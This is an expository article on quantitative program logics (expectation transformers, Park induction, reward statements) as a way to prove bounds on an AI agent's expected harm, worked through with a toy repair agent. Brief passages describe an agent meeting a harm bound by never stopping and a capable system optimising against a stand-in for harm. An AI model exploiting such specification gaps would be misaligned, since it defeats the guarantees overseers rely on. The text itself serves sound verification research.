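# Quantitative program logics as a language for specifying expected harm

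## Harm as a number attached to the outcome of a program

A program logic is a set of rules for proving, from the text of a computer program, what the program will do. Ordinary program logics deal with statements that are true or false, such as "the program stops" or "the list comes out sorted". A quantitative program logic uses numbers in place of true and false. With it, one can prove an upper bound on the probability that a program which makes random choices gives a wrong answer, or on the average number of steps it takes to finish. If one of the program's variables counts damage, one can use the same rules to prove an upper bound on the average damage.

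This last use connects the logics to AI safety. An AI agent, together with a mathematical description of its surroundings, is a program of this kind, and some researchers want guarantees about such agents to be proved numbers instead of test scores. The logics are older than this goal and developed through work on randomised algorithms, which is also the source of their basic vocabulary.

### Programs that make random choices

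Suppose an agent keeps trying to repair a server until an attempt succeeds. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2 and, independently, does one unit of harm with probability 1/100, for example by knocking a customer offline. The state has two variables: `done`, which is 0 or 1, and `harm`, which counts the units of harm so far.

A *state* assigns a value to every variable. The agent starts in the state where `done` and `harm` are both 0. If its first attempt fails, it could be in either of two states, one with `harm` at 0 and one with `harm` at 1.

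An ordinary program takes a starting state to a single final state, provided it stops. A *probabilistic program* makes random choices, so each starting state leads to a *distribution over final states*: the possible final states, each with its probability. Here is a one-line probabilistic program, the harmful part of a single attempt:

`with probability 1/100: harm := harm + 1; otherwise: do nothing`

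The sign `:=` means "gets the value". If `harm` starts at 0, it ends the line at 1 with probability 1/100 and at 0 with probability 99/100. The probabilities of a program's final states can add up to less than 1, because the program may never stop. Kaminski (2019), in *Advanced Weakest Precondition Calculi for Probabilistic Programs*, gives the example of a program that freezes with probability 1/3 and otherwise sets x to 5. Its only final state has probability 2/3, and the remaining 1/3 is the probability that it never stops.

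The *expected value* of a quantity is its average over the final states, weighted by their probabilities. For the line above, the expected value of `harm` is 1/100 × 1 + 99/100 × 0 = 1/100. The expected value usually depends on the program's starting state. Another of Kaminski's examples adds 5 to x with probability 4/5 and sets x to 10 with probability 1/5. If x stands for the starting value, the expected final value is 4/5 × (x + 5) + 1/5 × 10 = 4x/5 + 6, a formula that covers every starting state.

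The expected harm of the whole repair agent is simple enough to calculate by hand. The agent needs two attempts on average, and each attempt has an expected harm of 1/100, so the total is 1/50. Program logics are useful for programs where no such shortcut is obvious, and where a person who claims to have found one might be wrong.

### From true and false to numbers

The quantitative logics modify an older idea, the *Hoare triple*, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare. A Hoare triple consists of a precondition, a program and a postcondition. In the version Kaminski uses, the triple is valid if the program, started in any state that satisfies the precondition, stops in a state that satisfies the postcondition. For example, the triple with precondition `harm = 0`, program `harm := harm + 1` and postcondition `harm ≤ 3` is valid. Its precondition is stricter than necessary, since the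 program would also meet the postcondition from other starting states, and the triple gives no information about those.

In 1975 Edsger Dijkstra introduced the *weakest precondition*, which is true of exactly the starting states from which a program is guaranteed to stop with its postcondition satisfied. The calculation works backwards from the postcondition. For an assignment, it substitutes the assigned expression for the variable. If the program is `harm := harm + 1` and the postcondition is `harm ≤ 3`, the weakest precondition is `harm + 1 ≤ 3`, or `harm ≤ 2`.

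The outcome of a program can be measured with a number even when the program involves no randomness. Consider a program from Kaminski's thesis that sets x to 5 if y is positive and to 2 otherwise, and then sets y to x − 3. The weakest precondition for y² to be greater than 2 at the end is that y starts out positive. We can also ask for the final value of y², which is 4 if y starts out positive and 1 otherwise. This second answer determines the first. The same backward calculation produces both, except that for the second it carries a function with numerical values through the program instead of a condition.

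Kaminski also has an argument for wanting the number itself and not just a verdict against a fixed threshold. Suppose a randomised algorithm counts as correct when its error probability is at most 1/3. A very slow algorithm with error probability 1/3 then passes, and a fast one with 5/12 fails, even though one could run the fast one several times, take a majority vote, and get under the threshold while still being fast. (Kaminski puts the error after three runs at about 1/4. For a yes-or-no answer it is really about 0.38, and it takes seven runs to get below 1/3, but the argument survives the correction.)

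A program that makes random choices has no single final value, so the expected value is used instead. Dexter Kozen took this step in the early 1980s. *A probabilistic PDL* (Kozen, 1985) replaces Dijkstra's postconditions with functions of the state, and his weakest preconditions with expected values. It omits nondeterminism, meaning choices without assigned probabilities. *Probabilistic predicate transformers* (Morgan, McIver and colleagues, 1995) handles both kinds of choice together, and Kaminski's thesis builds on the calculus that Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan developed from that work.

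A function from states to non-negative numbers or infinity is usually called an *expectation*. The name is unfortunate, because the function is not itself an average. Morgan's *The Generalised Substitution Language extended to probabilistic programs* gives a better intuition, that an expectation describes how much each state is "worth". The function one averages over the final states is the *post-expectation*. The function of the starting state that gives that average, or bounds it, is the *pre-expectation*. In Kaminski's example above, x is the post-expectation and 4x/5 + 6 is the pre-expectation.

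Probabilities turn out to be a special case. Pick an event, and let a state be worth 1 if the event holds in it and 0 if it does not. The expected worth of the final state is then

(probability that the event holds) × 1 + (probability that it does not) × 0,

which is just the probability that the event holds. Morgan's example is a program that sets x to −y with probability 1/3 and to y with probability 2/3. What is the chance that x ends up at zero or above? It is 1/3 if y starts out negative, 2/3 if y starts out positive, and 1 if y is zero. One can read all three off a single pre-expectation.

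The statement "the chance of disaster is at most p" puts an upper bound on the expected value of a function that equals 1 in disastrous states and 0 in all others, so it needs no separate theory.

### Two kinds of specification

A *harm function* assigns each state a non-negative number, the amount of harm in that state. It is an expectation in the sense just described, except that higher values are worse. *Expected harm* is the average of the harm function over the final states of a program. For the repair agent, the obvious harm function is the value of `harm`. Another option is a function that is 1 when `harm` is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, which measures whether the agent does damage but not how often.

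Ranking programs by expected harm can give the opposite order from ranking them by the probability of any harm. Suppose one way of repairing the server does 1 unit of harm (a customer is offline) with probability 1/100, and another does 50 units (a database is lost) with probability 1/1000. The second is ten times less likely to do harm, but its expected harm is five times higher, at 0.05 against 0.01. Which comparison is right depends on whether losing a database is fifty times as bad as a customer being offline. The logics provide no way to determine this, because they take the harm function as given. A proof establishes an upper bound on the average of that function, and it is equally valid if the function leaves out the harms that people care about most.

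Given a harm function $h$, there are two kinds of statement one might want to prove. The first concerns a single program $C$ started in a state $\sigma$, and says that its expected harm is at most some bound $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{C,\sigma}[h] \le b$$

The bound may be a constant or depend on the starting state. If the repair agent starts with no harm done, the statement is true for $b = 1/50$ and false for any smaller $b$.

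The second kind concerns two programs. In the cases of interest they differ in their *policy*, the part of the program that chooses the agent's actions, while the rest, which models the surroundings, is the same in both. The statement is that switching from the second policy to the first adds at most $d$ to the expected harm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{C_1,\sigma}[h] - \mathbb{E}_{C_2,\sigma}[h] \le d$$

Suppose a more cautious repair agent takes a backup before each attempt, which halves the chance of harm per attempt to 1/200. Its expected harm is 1/100, so the original policy is worse by exactly 1/100. To bound the difference in both directions, one proves the statement twice, swapping the programs the second time.

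The first kind does not make the second redundant, because subtracting one upper bound from another does not bound the difference in expected harm. If we know only that two policies each have expected harm of at most 1/50, either one's expected harm could exceed the other's by as much as 1/50, and proving a smaller $d$ takes a further argument. That argument usually uses a *coupling*, which pairs the random outcomes of one program with those of the other. An operator replacing one version of an agent with another may be able to show that the new version adds little harm, even without a good estimate of the total harm either version does, because so much of what happens is common to both.

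### Guaranteed safe AI

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for wanting statements like these about AI systems. It uses the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* provides an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Where a full proof isn't feasible, the definition also allows weaker quantitative assurances, such as a bound on the probability of failure.

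An appendix to the paper makes this more precise. In it, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because a single distribution may not be justified for some things, especially human behaviour. A specification takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

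Quantitative program logics fit this scheme fairly directly. The policy and the world model together form a probabilistic program, with nondeterminism wherever the set contains more than one distribution. A harm function and a bound form the specification. The rules of the logic, together with some means of checking that each step follows them, serve as the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues also name probabilistic programs as a promising way to write world models, and discuss having language models write them.

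The verifier needs a formal language because a proof needs a statement with one exact meaning, and "the agent does no harm" does not have one. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. People disagree about borderline cases of harm, and whether a piece of advice turns out badly depends on many facts about the person who follows it. The specification therefore also relies heavily on the world model. Without one, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, but whether a command to delete a file is harmless or ruinous depends on what is in the file. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable stand-in for harm can track it well in normal conditions but stop doing so once a capable system is optimising against the stand-in.

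Another candidate for the formal language, suggested by Dalrymple and colleagues, is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a temporal logic whose formulas describe what happens during a run. PCTL states bounds on the probability of sequences of events. A typical requirement is "With probability at least 0.99, the repair succeeds within ten attempts." The repair agent meets this requirement, because its chance of ten straight failures is 1/1024. A program logic of the kind described here describes the final state, so expressing a requirement about order or timing takes an extra variable to record it. But basic PCTL compares probabilities with thresholds and cannot add up amounts of harm of different sizes.

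A bound on expected harm fits the 2024 definition of a specification even when the harm function is unbounded. Dalrymple and colleagues do not allow a specification to include an unbounded evaluation of the state of the world, because they want it to be possible to satisfy a specification completely, which removes the pressure to optimise further. The repair agent's harm function is unbounded, since there is no limit to the number of attempts. But the statement that expected harm is at most $b$ is either true or false, so it can be scored as 1 or 0, and a policy that meets the bound gains nothing by reducing the harm further.

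Guaranteed safe AI remains a research programme. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas, and says that world models built as sound abstractions of physical laws are still hard to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that the next generation of agents should learn world models that can be formally analysed as they interact with their environment, but only parts of this proposal have been demonstrated so far.

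## Working backwards from harm to a bound

The direct way to find a program's expected harm is to work forwards, listing every final state with its probability and then taking the weighted average of the harm. This takes a minute for a single attempt by the repair agent, but it gets much harder for longer programs because each coin flip can double the length of the list, and each new starting state needs a new list. Dijkstra's backward calculation, in Kozen's numerical version, starts with the harm function at the end of the program and works back one statement at a time. This gives the expected harm for all starting states at once.

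The operation that does this is the *expectation transformer*, usually written wp after Dijkstra's weakest precondition. For a program $C$ and a post-expectation $f$, $\mathrm{wp}(C, f)$ is the pre-expectation that gives the exact expected value of $f$ rather than just a bound on it.

### The rules for programs without loops

Each kind of statement has its own rule. In the table, $[G]$ is 1 in states where the condition $G$ holds and 0 otherwise. $f[x := E]$ is $f$ with the expression $E$ in place of the variable $x$.

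| Program | Pre-expectation for $f$ | Why it is right |
|---|---|---|
| `skip` (do nothing) | $f$ | The final state is the starting state. |
| `x := E` | $f[x := E]$ | The final value of `x` is the starting value of `E`, and no other variable changes. |
| `C1; C2` | $\mathrm{wp}(C_1, \mathrm{wp}(C_2, f))$ | A state between the two parts is worth the average of $f$ that $C_2$ will produce from it, so that average is what to take over the outcomes of $C_1$. |
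| `with probability p: C1; otherwise: C2` | $p \cdot \mathrm{wp}(C_1, f) + (1-p) \cdot \mathrm{wp}(C_2, f)$ | The overall average is the average of the two branches, weighted by the chance of taking each. |
| `if G: C1; otherwise: C2` | $[G] \cdot \mathrm{wp}(C_1, f) + [\text{not } G] \cdot \mathrm{wp}(C_2, f)$ | One bracket is 1 and the other is 0, so the formula picks out the branch that the program takes. |

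Kaminski also gives a rule for drawing a value from a distribution. For a uniform draw of `u` from the thousand whole numbers 0 to 999, it comes to

$$\frac{1}{1000} \sum_{v=0}^{999} f[u := v],$$

which is the random-choice rule with a thousand branches where there were two.

*Probabilistic Weakest Preconditions* (Katoen, 2018) uses a program that first sets x to 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, and then sets y to 0 with probability 1/3 and to 1 with probability 2/3. To find the chance that x and y end up equal, we start with the post-expectation $[x = y]$. Carrying it back over the second statement gives $\tfrac13 [x = 0] + \tfrac23 [x = 1]$, which is the chance of agreement after x is set but before y is. Carrying this back over the first statement gives $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 = \tfrac12$. The bias in y does not affect the result, because a fair coin agrees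 with any independent coin half the time.

The rules work on the program's text, so it takes a theorem to show that they give the average over final states. Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2020), in *Relatively Complete Verification of Probabilistic Programs*, state it under the name Kozen duality. For every starting state $\sigma$,

$$\mathrm{wp}(C, f)(\sigma) = \sum_{\tau} \mu(\tau) \cdot f(\tau),$$

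where $\tau$ ranges over the final states and $\mu(\tau)$ is the probability that $C$, started in $\sigma$, ends in $\tau$.

Two familiar properties of averages therefore also hold for wp. It is *monotone*, meaning that if $f \le g$ in every state, then $\mathrm{wp}(C, f) \le \mathrm{wp}(C, g)$ in every state. It is also *linear*, meaning that the pre-expectation of a sum is the sum of the pre-expectations, and doubling $f$ doubles the result. The argument below relies mostly on monotonicity.

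### One attempt by the repair agent

Here is the repair agent as a program:

```
while done = 0:
    u := uniform draw from 0, 1, ..., 999
    if u < 10: harm := harm + 1; otherwise: skip
    with probability 1/2: done := 1; otherwise: skip
```

Ten of the thousand values of `u` lead to harm, so the chance of harm is 1/100 per attempt. The coin flip on the last line decides whether the attempt succeeds. The repair is *pending* while `done` is 0.

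Suppose we estimate the harm still to come as $c$ units while the repair is pending and zero once it is done. Here $c$ is like the reserve an insurer sets aside for future claims. The value of a state is then $\text{harm} + c \cdot [\text{pending}]$. To find this value one attempt earlier, we work backwards through the loop body, from the last statement to the first.

1. Before the coin flip, there is an even chance that the repair succeeds and frees the reserve. The value is $\tfrac12 \cdot \text{harm} + \tfrac12 (\text{harm} + c \cdot [\text{pending}])$, or $\text{harm} + \tfrac{c}{2} \cdot [\text{pending}]$.
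2. Before the `if` line, one branch has `harm + 1` in place of `harm` and the other is the same as before. Together they give $\text{harm} + [u < 10] + \tfrac{c}{2} \cdot [\text{pending}]$.
3. Before the draw, $[u < 10]$ turns into its average, 10/1000. The result is $\text{harm} + 0.01 + \tfrac{c}{2} \cdot [\text{pending}]$.

So if a pending repair needs a reserve of $c$ after an attempt, it needs $0.01 + c/2$ before it.

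### Loops as repeated unrolling

None of the rules so far covers the `while` line, because a loop has no fixed number of passes. Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024), in *J-P*, get to the missing rule by noting that `while G: C` does exactly the same as a program that checks $G$ once, and then either runs $C$ followed by the whole loop again, or stops. The rules in the table do apply to this second program. If $X$ is the loop's pre-expectation for $f$, they give the equation

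$$X = [\text{not } G] \cdot f + [G] \cdot \mathrm{wp}(C, X).$$

Write $\Phi(X)$ for the right-hand side. It is the value of a state if the loop makes at most one more pass and we then value the result by $X$. A solution of the equation is a *fixed point* of $\Phi$, a function that $\Phi$ leaves as it is. The loop rule takes the least one, meaning the fixed point that is lowest in every state:

$$\mathrm{wp}(\texttt{while } G\texttt{: } C,\; f) = \text{the least fixed point of } \Phi.$$

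The word "least" matters even for the repair agent, whose equation has infinitely many solutions. For any $k \ge 0$, one of them is

$$\text{harm} + (0.02 + k \cdot 101^{\text{harm}}) \cdot [\text{pending}].$$

The extra term has the same expected value after each pass as before it. An attempt multiplies $101^{\text{harm}}$ by $0.99 + 0.01 \cdot 101 = 2$ on average, but half of all attempts succeed and remove the term. With $k = 1$, this solution would put the agent's expected harm at 1.02 instead of 0.02. The additional unit of harm never occurs in any run, because the solution always assigns it to the next attempt.

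Unrolling the loop shows why the least solution is free of this. Start from the function that is 0 everywhere and apply $\Phi$ over and over. Katoen shows that after $n$ applications one has the pre-expectation of a cut-off version of the loop, which may check its condition at most $n$ times. A run that reaches the cut-off counts as zero. For the repair agent, starting with no harm done, the values are:

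| Attempts allowed | Expected harm, counting only runs that finish |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.01375 |
| 4 | 0.01625 |
| 9 | 0.01979 |

The numbers never go down, because a later cut-off can only add finished runs. The limit includes every run that finishes and no others. By Kleene's fixed-point theorem, this limit is the least fixed point.

### Park induction

To read 0.02 off that table, one has to guess the pattern and find its limit. For most loops this is hard, and it is more than we need if all we want is an upper bound. A theorem known as *Park induction*, after David Park, who published it in 1969, replaces the infinite sequence with a single pass:

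$$\text{if } \Phi(I) \le I \text{ in every state, then } \mathrm{wp}(\texttt{while } G\texttt{: } C,\; f) \le I \text{ in every state.}$$

The proof starts from $0 \le I$, which holds because expectations are never negative. Since wp is monotone, so is $\Phi$, and applying it to both sides gives $\Phi(0) \le \Phi(I)$. By assumption $\Phi(I) \le I$, so $\Phi(0) \le I$. Applying $\Phi$ again gives $\Phi(\Phi(0)) \le \Phi(I) \le I$, and repeating this step shows that every value in the unrolling sequence is at most $I$. The limit of the sequence, which is the loop's pre-expectation, is therefore also at most $I$.

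A function $I$ is a *quantitative invariant* of the loop if it passes the test, which has two parts. In states where the loop stops, $I$ must be at least $f$. In states where the loop continues, the average of $I$ after one more pass must be no higher than its current value.

One candidate for the repair agent is $I = \text{harm} + 0.02 \cdot [\text{pending}]$. Where the repair is done, $I$ equals `harm`, which is the post-expectation, so the first part holds. Where it is pending, the calculation above turns a reserve of 0.02 into $0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02$. One pass therefore leaves $I$ unchanged, so the loop's expected final harm is at most $I$. The agent starts with `harm` at 0 and the repair pending, so $I$ starts at 0.02. This is the same bound of 1/50 found earlier by counting attempts, but this argument doesn't use the number of attempts.

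A bound of 0.015 fails the test, because one pass turns a reserve of 0.015 into $0.01 + 0.0075 = 0.0175$, which is higher. A reserve of 0.03 becomes 0.025, which is lower, so the test succeeds and proves a true but loose bound. In general, the test is $0.01 + c/2 \le c$, which holds exactly when $c$ is at least 0.02.

A loose bound can sometimes be tightened by applying $\Phi$ to it. If $I$ passes the test then so does $\Phi(I)$, again because $\Phi$ is monotone. Starting from 0.03, repeated applications give 0.025, 0.0225, 0.02125 and so on, approaching 0.02, and each of these values is a valid bound. This does not always reach the best bound. The strange solution with $k = 1$ gives a valid bound of 1.02, which further applications do not improve.

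A failed test does not show that the bound is false, either. Suppose we raise the good invariant's value from 1.02 to 6, but only in states where the repair is pending and exactly one unit of harm has happened. The new function is still an upper bound everywhere, since we only raised it. But one pass from the agent's starting state now gives an average of 0.0449, well above the limit of 0.02, so the function fails the test as an invariant. It fails because its value in the changed states is too high relative to its value in the states that lead to them. Similarly, in ordinary induction, a true statement can be the wrong induction hypothesis.

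Kaminski shows that ordinary induction on the natural numbers is Park induction applied to sets of numbers, and that the classical rule for loops in Hoare logic also follows from Park induction. Kozen's 1985 logic already included the version for probabilistic loops.

### Finding an invariant and checking one

Kaminski breaks the method into three steps: find a candidate $I$, apply $\Phi$ to it once, and check whether it went down. The last two steps are *local*. They concern a single pass through the loop from an arbitrary state, so nobody has to reason about the hundredth attempt or the ninety-nine before it. The check must hold for every state, including states with a million units of harm, but for the repair agent one line of algebra covers them all.

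Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. That step is easy for the repair agent because a sensible guess at the invariant's form, "harm so far plus a constant while pending", leaves only one unknown number and one inequality to solve. The program $C_{geo}$ in *Aiming Low Is Harder* (Hark, Kaminski and colleagues, 2020) is similar. It flips a fair coin until it gets heads, adding 1 to a counter `b` at every failure, and an invariant is `b`, plus 1 while the loop is still running. But the same paper also treats the coupon collector, a program that draws coupons at random until it has at least one of each of $N$ kinds. Analysing its running time requires an invariant containing the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$, which nothing in the program's text suggests. Automatic tools can find invariants for some kinds of loop.

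Someone deciding whether to trust a bound can redo the check using only the program and the invariant. It doesn't matter whether the invariant came from a derivation, a search or a guess, because a wrong one will fail the check.

More generally, if each attempt does one unit of harm with probability $q$ and, independently, succeeds with probability $p > 0$, the test becomes $q + (1-p)c \le c$, and the smallest reserve that passes is $q/p$. This gives $0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02$ for the original agent and $0.005 / 0.5 = 0.01$ for the cautious one that takes a backup first.

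### Putting components together

Different people write and change the parts of a large system at different times. The sequence rule lets us prove a bound for the whole system by analyzing each part separately, using the pre-expectation of one part as the post-expectation of the part before it.

Suppose the repair agent now works in three stages. The first is a triage step, which with probability 9/10 finds that no repair is necessary and sets `done` to 1, and otherwise sets `done` to 0. The second is the repair loop as before, except that each attempt also adds 1 to a variable `tries`. The third is a server restart, which takes longer the more attempts there have been, and so adds 0.001 · `tries` to `harm`.

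We start with the restart. By the assignment rule, its pre-expectation is $\text{harm} + 0.001 \cdot \text{tries}$, and this becomes the post-expectation of the loop. Each attempt now costs 0.011 on average, 0.01 directly and 0.001 through the later restart, so the reserve has to be 0.022 instead of 0.02. The invariant is

$$\text{harm} + 0.001 \cdot \text{tries} + 0.022 \cdot [\text{pending}],$$

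and the check goes through as before, since $0.011 + 0.011 = 0.022$. This invariant in turn becomes the post-expectation of the triage step. Only one case in ten needs the reserve, so the result is $\text{harm} + 0.001 \cdot \text{tries} + 0.0022$. If both counters start at 0, the expected harm of the whole system is at most 0.0022.

Park induction gives only an upper bound on the loop's pre-expectation, but the next step can safely use that bound in place of the exact value. Because of monotonicity, a post-expectation that is too high never leads to a pre-expectation that is too low.

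If someone later rewrites the triage step, the proofs for the loop and the restart still hold, and only the last short calculation needs redoing. If someone rewrites the restart, the rest of the proof still holds as long as the new pre-expectation is no higher than the old one in any state. If it is higher in some state, the loop may need a new invariant.

In the example, the restart's harm depends on how many attempts the loop made. A function of the state can carry that information from one part to the next, but a single number for the loop, such as "at most 0.02 units of harm", cannot.

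### The same number as an expected total reward

A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of a system that moves from state to state partly by choice and partly by chance, and researchers in reinforcement learning use it to describe an agent's task. In each state certain actions are available, and each action comes with probabilities for the next state. States also carry rewards, which add up along the way. (The word is awkward here, since our rewards will be amounts of harm.)

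Every probabilistic program gives rise to such a process. Each state records the part of the program left to run and the values of the variables, and each step of execution moves to a new state. A run that finishes in a state $\tau$ collects a reward of $f(\tau)$. In 2024 Batz and colleagues proved that the expected total reward of this process equals the wp of the program, for every program in their language and every post-expectation. If every choice in the program has a probability, each state has just one action and the process is an ordinary Markov chain. Otherwise, one takes the minimum or maximum expected reward over all ways of making the choices that have no probabilities.

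*Bellman's equations* connect a program's wp to its expected reward. In these equations, a state's value is its own reward plus the average value of the states that may come next, under the best or worst action. The equation for a loop has the same form, and in both cases the correct answer is the least solution. Textbook versions of this result assume that all rewards and expected totals are finite. Using that assumption to prove the wp rules correct would be circular, because one would first have to show that the expected value is finite, which is the sort of thing the rules are for. Batz and colleagues therefore proved a version that allows infinite values. They prove that wp equals the expected reward by using Park induction once in each direction. The wp of a program passes the test for Bellman's equations, and the expected reward passes the test for the loop.

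Their programming language also has a statement `reward(r)`, which collects a reward of $r$ on the spot. Its rule is to add $r$ to the post-expectation. With it, the repair agent can do without the variable `harm`. Replace `harm := harm + 1` by `reward(1)`, use 0 as the post-expectation, and the invariant shrinks to $0.02 \cdot [\text{pending}]$. (The two versions can differ for programs that may run forever, but the repair agent stops with probability 1.)

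The counter `harm` has no upper limit, so the first version of the agent has infinitely many states, while the second has finitely many. Katoen points out that existing model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can do the calculation for programs with finitely many states, without anyone having to find an invariant. The wp rules are most useful when the states can't be explored one by one, either because a variable is unbounded or because the program should meet its bound for every value of some parameter.

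### Invariants as supermartingales

Probability theorists called quantities that do not rise on average *supermartingales* well before anyone applied them to programs. A supermartingale is a sequence of random quantities in which the expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never more than the current value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a casino, where every bet is fair or worse for the gambler.

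To get one from a loop, follow a run and write down the value of $I$ after each pass, switching to $f$ once the loop has stopped. Hark and colleagues show that if $I$ is a quantitative invariant, and its averages are finite, this sequence is a supermartingale. The repair agent's sequence starts at 0.02. After the first attempt there are four possibilities:

| First attempt | Probability | $\text{harm} + 0.02 \cdot [\text{pending}]$ |
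|---|---|---|
| Succeeds, no harm | 0.495 | 0 |
| Succeeds, harm | 0.005 | 1 |
| Fails, no harm | 0.495 | 0.02 |
| Fails, harm | 0.005 | 1.02 |

The average of the last column is $0.005 + 0.0099 + 0.0051 = 0.02$, so the value has stayed the same on average. In a single run it usually drops to 0 and occasionally jumps to around 1. An invariant guarantees only that the value does not rise on average, so an individual run can do much more harm than the bound.

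The two traditions overlap a good deal. Batz and colleagues remarked in 2020 that martingale-based verification methods can be expressed in terms of wp. The translation also gives a second proof of Park induction. Since the average of the sequence never rises, it is at most $I(\sigma)$ after any number of passes through the loop, where $\sigma$ is the starting state. Hark and colleagues extend this bound to the point when the loop has finished by using *Fatou's lemma*, the standard result that, for quantities that are never negative, the average of the limit is at most the limit of the averages.

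The average of the limit need not equal the limit of the averages. For example, let $x$ be a random number between 0 and 1, and let the $n$-th value be $n$ if $x$ is below $1/n$, and 0 otherwise. The average is $n \cdot 1/n = 1$ at every step, but for any $x$ the values are 0 from some point on, so the limit has average 0. The average can therefore drop in the limit, though it can never rise. An upper bound still holds after a drop, which is why Park induction needs no condition on whether or how fast the loop stops. The corresponding rule for lower bounds is false without further conditions.

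## Harm in runs that never end, and bounds from below

The expectation transformer wp averages the harm function over final states, and a run that never stops has no final state. It adds nothing to the average, however much damage it does. The plainest case is this program:

```
while true:
    harm := harm + 1
```

This loop's expected final harm is 0. Here $\Phi(X)$ is $X$ with `harm + 1` in place of `harm`, so $\Phi(0) = 0$. The constant 0 is therefore an invariant, and Park induction gives an upper bound of 0. The bound is correct because expected final harm is a probability-weighted sum over final states, and this loop has none.

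An agent can therefore meet a bound on expected final harm by never stopping. An agent that does one unit of harm and then hangs has an expected final harm of 0. The same problem arises if a version of the repair agent starts disconnecting one customer after another for ever when its first attempt fails. Only the runs in which the first attempt succeeds reach a final state, and they contribute 1/2 × 1/100 = 0.005. The original agent's expected final harm is 0.02, so by this measure the new one is four times safer.

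### Counting harm when it happens

The most direct repair is to replace the counter with reward statements, which add up the harm as it happens. The endless loop becomes `while true: reward(1)`, with post-expectation 0. Its equation is $X = 1 + X$, whose only solution is infinity. No finite invariant passes the test, since $1 + I \le I$ is false for every finite $I$. The agent that does one unit of harm and then hangs now has an expected harm of 1.

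Schröer and Katoen (2026), in *Highly Incremental*, describe the same problem for running times. If a program counts its steps in a variable and the post-expectation reads that variable at the end, an endless loop appears to take no time. They prove that a reward statement inside the loop gives the correct expected running time, whether or not the loop stops.

Infinity is the right total for endless damage, but it is a blunt answer for an agent that runs continuously by design. A monitoring agent with an expected harm of 0.01 per step has an infinite total, and so does one with 0.0001 per step. One way to tell them apart is *discounting*, which multiplies harm at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some factor $\gamma$ below 1. Schröer and Katoen do this inside the program, with an extra variable that counts steps:

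```
while true:
    reward(0.01 · 0.99^t)
    t := t + 1
```

The invariant is $0.99^t$. Working backwards through the loop body, we get $0.99^{t+1}$ from the assignment, and the reward statement adds $0.01 \cdot 0.99^t$. The sum is $0.99^t \cdot (0.99 + 0.01) = 0.99^t$, so a pass through the loop leaves the invariant unchanged. Since `t` starts at 0, the discounted harm is at most 1.

Another way is to fix a horizon and pay the reward only while `t` is below some number of steps. Dividing the total by the number of steps, and letting that number grow, gives a long-run average. For a loop that does 0.01 units of harm per step for ever, the measures come out as follows:

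| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Counter read in the final state | 0 |
| Reward statements | infinity |
| Reward statements, discounted by 0.99 per step | 1 |
| Reward statements, first 1,000 steps only | 10 |
| Long-run average per step | 0.01 |

Discounting and horizons both reduce how much late harm counts. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a thousand units of harm at step 1,000 count as about 0.04 units. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, harm at step 1,001 is not counted at all. Whoever writes the specification has to choose the factor or the horizon, and a proof cannot show that the choice was sensible.

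The remaining fix keeps the counter but adds a separate proof of *almost-sure termination*, meaning that the program stops with probability 1. The counter and the reward statements then give the same expected harm. The usual certificate is a *ranking supermartingale*, a non-negative quantity that falls by at least 1 on average with each pass through the loop. For the repair agent, $2 \cdot [\text{pending}]$ works because it falls from 2 to an average of 1. This certificate exists only when the expected number of passes is finite. A walk that moves up or down by one with equal probability reaches zero with probability 1, but takes infinitely long on average, so it needs a different argument. No algorithm can decide almost-sure termination for every program. For programs that stop with a probability below 1, *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (2024) gives a rule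 for bounding that probability from below. The rule works because, for any target below the true probability, the program stops with at least the target probability without leaving some finite set of states.

### Other measures of the total

Reward statements have a drawback of their own. The total is not stored in any variable, so a post-expectation cannot refer to it, and there is no obvious way to ask for the probability that total harm reaches some threshold. The main contribution of Schröer and Katoen is a mechanical rewriting of the program that solves this. Let $f$ be any function that never decreases. The rewritten program keeps a running total, collects $f(0)$ at the start, and replaces each `reward(a)` with

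```
reward(f(total + a) − f(total))
total := total + a
```

Each reward adds the new value of $f$ and subtracts the old one, so after any number of rewards the sum is $f(\text{total})$. The expected reward of the rewritten program is therefore the expected value of $f$ applied to the original total, even for runs that never end.

To find the probability that the repair agent ever does harm, let $f(x)$ be 1 if $x \ge 1$ and 0 otherwise. The statement `reward(1)` then adds 1 for the first unit of harm and 0 for any later one. A pending repair with no harm so far needs a reserve $c$ with $c = 0.01 + 0.99 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot c$, which gives $c = 2/101$, or about 0.0198. This is slightly below the expected harm of 0.02 because a few runs do harm more than once. With the same $f$, the endless loop from the start of this section has value 1.

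Squares and the excess over a budget work the same way. Researchers had previously built a separate calculus for many of these measures, each with its own soundness proof, whereas the rewritten programs need only the ordinary wp rules. Schröer and Katoen checked upper bounds for several examples with Caesar, an existing verification tool. Like the counter `harm`, the running total can give a program infinitely many states. Schröer and Katoen leave programs with nondeterminism to future work, because the unassigned choices could depend on the extra information in the total.

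### What lower bounds are for

The bounds so far have been upper bounds, but refuting a safety claim requires a lower bound. Suppose a vendor claims that the repair agent's expected harm is at most 0.015. Unrolling the loop refutes this claim, because the first four attempts already contribute 0.01625 to the expected harm and further attempts can only add more. A failed search for an invariant would not refute it.

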